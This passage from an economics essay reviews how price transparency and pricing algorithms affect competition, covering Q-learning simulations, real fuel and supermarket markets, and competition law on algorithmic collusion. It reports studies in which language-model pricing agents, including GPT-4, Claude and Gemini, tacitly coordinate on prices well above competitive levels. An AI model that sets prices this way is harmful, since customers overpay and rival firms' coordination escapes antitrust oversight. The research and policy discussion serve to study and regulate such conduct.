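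Firms can also choose to make themselves easier to watch. Under leniency laws, a cartel member that brings evidence to the authorities can escape punishment, which makes explicit cartels riskier. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016), in *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, followed listed American companies from 1994 to 2012 as the countries their industries traded with adopted such laws. The companies most exposed to the new laws became less likely to redact details, which can include prices and quantities, from the customer contracts they had to file publicly. For example, after Canada adopted its leniency programme in 1999, three American drug companies stopped redacting their sales contracts. Managers also told analysts more about their products.

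Profits held up at companies that disclosed more and fell at those that didn't. Companies also said less about their competitive position, which might interest regulators, whereas one would expect them to reveal more of everything if they simply wanted to attract investors. Bourveau and colleagues interpret this as a move from explicit to tacit collusion. The evidence is indirect because they couldn't observe tacit collusion itself, but it suggests that rules written to help investors can also help firms monitor one another.

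### When buyers learn more than rivals

Publishing prices has also made markets more competitive. From May 2015, Israeli supermarket chains had to post online the price of every item in every store. For *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2019) hired a survey firm to collect prices in stores before the rule took effect. They compared how these prices later changed with changes in four groups of prices that the rule did not newly expose, including those in the chains' online shops and in small grocers exempt from the rule. Supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to these groups, mostly at the more expensive chains.

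Few shoppers used the new comparison websites, but newspapers and broadcasters could now easily compare chains, and discount chains cited those comparisons in advertisements. A shopper who buys dozens of items would struggle to check every price, so an independent ranking of whole baskets was more useful than the raw data. Buyers benefited because someone with an interest in reaching them put the information in a usable form.

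The German fuel market helps to separate the effect of informing buyers from that of informing rivals. Since September 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a central database, which drivers can check through apps. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, point out that the large oil companies already made their stations check nearby competitors several times a day, so sellers learned little from the database. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7 per cent and diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent relative to prices at French stations. The smaller fall for diesel fits the explanation that prices fell because drivers were better informed, since diesel drivers cover about twice the distance and had more reason to compare prices before the database existed.

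So the effect of transparency depends on who learns something new and can act on it. In Denmark and Chile, rivals appear to have made more use of the published prices than buyers did, at least where buyers searched little. In Germany and Israel, buyers gained more, directly or through advertising. But an initial fall in prices may not last, because firms can take years to find a collusive equilibrium that a transparency rule makes possible. Luco cites a study of Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices and took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate.

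Removing information does not always restore competition either. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) examines a petrol market in which several firms had shared detailed price data. After an antitrust settlement, one firm lost access while the others kept theirs, and competition weakened. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond quickly to them, so it is in effect committed to its own price, and the others can set theirs without risking a quick response.

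### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Pricing software can both detect a price cut and respond to it automatically. The question is whether programs find collusive strategies that nobody designed. Salcedo's theorem about firms that read one another's algorithms assumes sophisticated players, but the programs in most experiments start with no knowledge of the market.

The usual starting point is a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, in which two firms sold similar products and each let a Q-learning program set its price. Such a program keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. It tries actions at random at first and updates the table from the profits it earns. Here the situation was the pair of prices in the previous round, and 15 possible prices per firm made 225 situations. The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price.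 When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and then both raised their prices again. Calvano and colleagues described this as a scheme of rewards and punishments.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices ended about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and the same pattern followed a forced price cut in nearly every pair. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested whether the apparent punishment would deter a firm that looked for the best way to cheat.

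In the original test, the one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs of programs, but the best possible deviation raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. A forced price increase also set off a price war in most pairs, which is hard to explain as a way of enforcing a high price. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs would have returned to the same prices from any starting point, so their return after a cut is weak evidence of punishment.

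When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs that had learned separately, four-fifths of the price increase disappeared, because each program had adjusted to one particular partner. The high prices had persisted because neither program had found the profitable deviations, so most of these outcomes were not equilibria. Calvano and colleagues had also reported that only about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium along the path of play, and that few reached a subgame-perfect one.

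Other critics also attribute the high prices to poor learning. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin blame insufficient experimentation. John Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs set competitive prices if they also estimate, after each round, what they would have earned at the prices they didn't choose. But better learning doesn't always remove collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes more advanced programs that, in some runs, learned to collude much faster than Q-learning does. Their strategies in those runs were best responses to each other, so poor learning doesn't explain the high prices.

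The type of market matters too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a market with identical goods, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached prices close to cost. Pairs that used rivals' prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned got there within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000. Seeing a rival's price therefore made these programs compete sooner, because they used that information to find profitable price cuts rather than to plan retaliation.

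Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software can still reduce competition. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that their study found higher margins in local markets with two firms after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Assad and colleagues had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. A program that only predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too, so the pattern suggests an effect on competition. It doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

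### Language models that set prices

Language models can keep prices high without millions of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers told the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In every version of the main experiment, the agents typically reached prices well above the competitive level. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to near-monopoly profits, while one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales led to prices that were lower but still elevated.

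Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, though 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. To test whether such concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more. Premise 3 requires that expected retaliation helps keep prices up, and this experiment is better evidence of that than a price chart. It doesn't show that undercutting would actually have been unprofitable. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

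Collusion can depend on how much agents see of each other's past prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents with full access to past prices charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. When one of them had less access to the other's past prices, the markup fell to 7 per cent, which is consistent with the idea that an agent can't threaten to punish price cuts it can't detect. With more sellers, the markup first rose to 36 per cent with three agents, then fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

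In the market with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they chose a price every round after reading the full history of both firms' prices. Models that worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices moved towards competition. The setups differed in several ways, so visibility alone may not explain the result. Still, the same technology led to different outcomes in the same game, and Bichler and colleagues describe repeated-game theory as "an existence theory, not a selection theory".

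Firms may also use different models. Lee put four agents in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies with little or no reasoning. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from full collusion. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for DeepSeek and zero for GPT. Customers of the GPT firms didn't benefit, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to lead prices upwards, while Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and collected more of the profit.

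### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, and high prices alone don't prove one. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, the American judge Richard Posner wrote that it is "difficult to prove illegal collusion without witnesses to an agreement" (quoted by Bourveau and colleagues). When programs set prices in response to public prices, there may be no such witnesses. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) identifies this as a main difficulty for regulators, since the law focuses on overt communication and the programs communicate only through the prices they set.

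Authorities can act more easily when competitors share confidential data through the same supplier. In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used private lease information supplied by landlords to advise their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data access as support for the theory behind the case.

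Some American states have gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing a business into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. In the European Union, the ban on cartels covers looser "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The European Commission said in its 2023 guidelines that firms can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set their prices. Firms may still adapt independently to what their competitors do.

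These rules deal mainly with shared software, shared data and contact between firms. They don't clearly cover two petrol stations that buy separate programs, each of which tracks the rival station's posted prices and learns not to undercut them. Fish and colleagues report that Justice Department official Daniel Glad said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But a duty to understand one's software doesn't establish which independent pricing strategies are illegal.

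Some researchers propose testing an algorithm's behaviour instead of looking for an agreement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses an audit that tests whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently in response to the same market conditions. It says the audit can catch both programs that have learned collusive strategies and programs that learn badly, which is useful because customers overpay in either case. But an auditor who doesn't know a firm's true costs can mistake a collusive price for the competitive price of a firm with higher costs.

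### Whose payoffs the theorems count

Competition law often tries to make cooperation between sellers fail. A damages contract like the traders' would guarantee the petrol stations the monopoly price, so courts refuse to enforce cartel contracts. Leniency laws go further and reward a cartel member for defecting, which in effect deliberately keeps sellers in a prisoner's dilemma.

The monopoly price is efficient in the economist's sense if only the two stations count, although it costs drivers at least 9 and gains the stations 4. Adding the drivers as players would change what counts as efficient, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the monopoly price as an equilibrium. Each driver buys too little to punish a station alone, and drivers could free-ride on a boycott, as with any other collective punishment.

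Cooperation can also help outsiders. If two countries keep an agreement to cut pollution that drifts across a third, the third benefits without being a player. The two countries, the two stations and the two traders could all have the same payoff table. A proof that players sustain cooperation, or even that cooperation is their only equilibrium, covers only the payoffs in that table, so it can't show whether their cooperation helps or harms anyone else.
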